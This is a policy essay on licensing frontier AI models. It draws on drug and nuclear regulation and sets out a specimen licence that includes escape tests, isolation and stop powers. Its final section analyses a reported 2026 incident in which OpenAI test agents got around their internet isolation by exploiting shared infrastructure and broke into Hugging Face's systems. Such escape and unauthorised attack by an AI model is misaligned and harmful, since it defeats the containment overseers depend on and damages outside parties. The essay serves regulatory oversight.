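The need for clear standards conflicts with the case for starting with broad principles. If the law required only that Tarn's model be "safe and secure", a court might conclude that officials had too much discretion. Legislators could put the principle in the statute and require the authority to agree specific tests with Tarn before training. The tests could then change from one licence to the next, and Tarn would still know how officials would judge its model.

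Some tests would need a stronger justification because they depend on the content of a model's answers, such as a condition that makes a model refuse questions about biological weapons. Courts allow such restrictions only if they serve a compelling interest and are narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher think preventing biological attacks could be a compelling interest, and they compare it to a 2010 decision that upheld limits on support for terrorist groups. They are less sure judges would accept predictions about humans losing control of AI.

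Congress would have to create the system. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of major economic or political significance, and Mark and Scher found no agency with such authority over frontier AI. Writing the rules could also take too long. White House review of a draft can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final version 90 more. That adds up to at least seven months, not counting the time to write the rules and answer the comments.

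Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI licensing from these steps. But public comment lets outsiders point out mistakes before a rule takes effect, which is valuable when the regulator is new to the subject. Congress could instead let the authority issue technical standards that expire after a year unless the authority completes the normal process.

The history of drug regulation shows why the law must say what happens if the regulator misses a deadline. *Certified Safe* recounts that the 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to stop an unsafe drug, after which the drug could go on sale. When a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but *Certified Safe* counts only 17 cases in the United States.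 In 1962 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days and required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold. Approving a high-risk model automatically when the regulator misses its deadline is therefore a poor choice. A safer rule would let Tarn ask a court to order a decision.

### What review costs and what it prevents

Faster review depends heavily on staff. Guha and colleagues cite a median FDA review time for new drugs of 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992, and 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. From 1992, Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. In the 2025 fiscal year, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million. Guha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the FDA may have saved some of the time by accepting less evidence.

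The fee is tiny compared with the median cost of developing a drug, which one estimate puts at $1.14 billion. That estimate covers 63 of the 355 new products the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. It includes spending on laboratory research and failed drugs, so it does not measure the cost of regulation alone.

Nuclear applications can also be expensive to prepare. NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million on the application for its small reactor design. The NRC completed its technical review of the design in 2020, after about three and a half years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors. The five-year approval process for Boeing's 737 MAX, from 2012 to 2017, did not prevent the mistake.

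Economists have tried to compare the harm caused by delay with the harm that review prevents. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster drug reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe had taken no more than about 56,000. On those figures, the earlier delays had lost more years of life than they saved. But *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. These results are compatible because hiring more reviewers can speed up decisions safely, while a deadline without enough reviewers may lead them to rush.

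The same calculation is harder for AI. Researchers can estimate how many patients a drug would have helped during a delay, but a frontier model has many uses, and a catastrophe that review prevented would leave no record. A ten-month review could also last longer than a model's time at the frontier. An AI authority would therefore need to do much of its work during training, with staff who could keep up. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could easily hire and keep such staff. Fees could pay for higher salaries, but the authority's income should not depend on how many licences it grants.

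### A specimen licence

The licence below covers one class, general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its figures are illustrative because no regulator has established safe values for them.

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Tarn must apply before it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, counting later training. It must also apply within seven days if a smaller model reaches the authority's danger level on a cyber or biological test. |
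| Licensed activity | The licence covers training, testing, internal use and outside access. Tarn needs separate written permission to begin each one. |
| Risk standard | With its safeguards on, the model must not substantially help a non-expert to cause more than 50 deaths, compared with tools available on 1 January 2023. Experts must fail to obtain such help in 2,000 hours of attempts. The model must not escape from a secure test system in 1,000 runs. |
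| Evidence | Tarn submits a safety case and a test plan before training. The authority chooses an independent assessor, pays it from licence fees and decides what it examines. The assessor sees all results, including failed tests. |
| Operating conditions | Tarn keeps the weights in approved facilities and isolates its test systems from the internet. It records everything that its AI agents do, and keeps someone on duty who can stop any run within 10 minutes. |
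| Changes | Tarn may correct errors without asking if no danger score rises. It needs approval to add more than 10% to the training compute, weaken a safeguard, give the model new access to outside systems, publish the weights or accept a new controlling owner. |
| Duration | The licence lasts two years. On renewal, the authority examines the whole system under current standards. |
| Incident duties | Tarn reports any escape, attempted escape or unauthorised communication between agents within 24 hours of having reason to suspect it. It warns anyone affected at the same time and submits a full analysis within 30 days. |
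| Suspension and revocation | The authority may stop any licensed activity at once if it has evidence of serious and immediate danger, but must hold a hearing within seven days. It may revoke the licence after a hearing if Tarn gave false evidence or seriously broke a condition. |
| Time limits | The authority decides on training within 60 days and on each later activity within 30. It may extend each period once, by 30 days, with written reasons. If it misses a deadline, Tarn may ask a court to order a decision within 10 days. |
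| Appeal | Tarn may appeal to a technical panel, which has 15 days to decide, and then to a federal court. The authority must prove that it had good grounds for a refusal. |
| Funding and staff | Tarn pays the full cost of the review, whatever the result. At least four examiners handle the case. They may not own shares in an AI company, or work for Tarn for two years afterwards. |

The risk standard is the weakest part of the specimen, because passing the tests would prove less than it appears to. If a model never escapes in 1,000 independent runs, that gives 95% confidence only that it would escape in fewer than about 0.3% of similar runs. The test results would still be consistent with almost 300 escapes if Tarn ran the model 100,000 times. Real use may also differ from the tests. The licence therefore has to rely on isolation, monitoring and the power to stop a run, as well as the tests.

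Experts could also disagree about what counts as "substantial" help. The authority could reduce the disagreement by publishing examples, but secrecy about weapons would limit their detail.

### Testing the specimen against the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during internal tests of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable research model, used only internally, was mainly responsible. A licence that covered only deployment would therefore not have applied to it.

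The specimen covers testing and internal use, so it would have applied if the model met the trigger. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol without giving its training compute. If the compute was below 10^26 FLOP, the specimen would have applied only if the model reached the danger level in the cyber tests. But the incident happened during cyber tests, and a smaller model might cause harm before anyone had recorded its score. The authority could close this gap by requiring permission before any developer tests a model's ability to attack real computer systems.

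A rule requiring isolation would not have been enough, because OpenAI already had controls meant to isolate the models, and the models got past them by exploiting weaknesses in shared infrastructure. Under the specimen, an assessor would have examined those controls before the tests began and might have found the weaknesses. The person on duty could have stopped the runs, but only after noticing what the agents were doing.

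The models were also running with reduced safeguards. There is often a good reason for this, since testers learn little about a model's ability to carry out an attack if it refuses to attempt one. But a licence that requires such tests can create danger. Testing needs stronger isolation than ordinary use, so the specimen treats it as a separate activity.

The duty to report near misses might have helped most. The behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The duty would not have covered signs that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, and to find those the authority would have needed examiners with access to the records of what the agents did.

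The starting point for the reporting deadline also matters. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, and announced this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). It would have met a 24-hour deadline that began with that conclusion. The specimen's deadline begins when a developer has reason to suspect an incident, which could have been much earlier than 20 July, though OpenAI and the authority might have disagreed about the date.

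OpenAI also asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, and they produced a 91-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the weeks when the behaviour first appeared. Under the specimen, the authority would have set the dates, and the assessor could have started in May.
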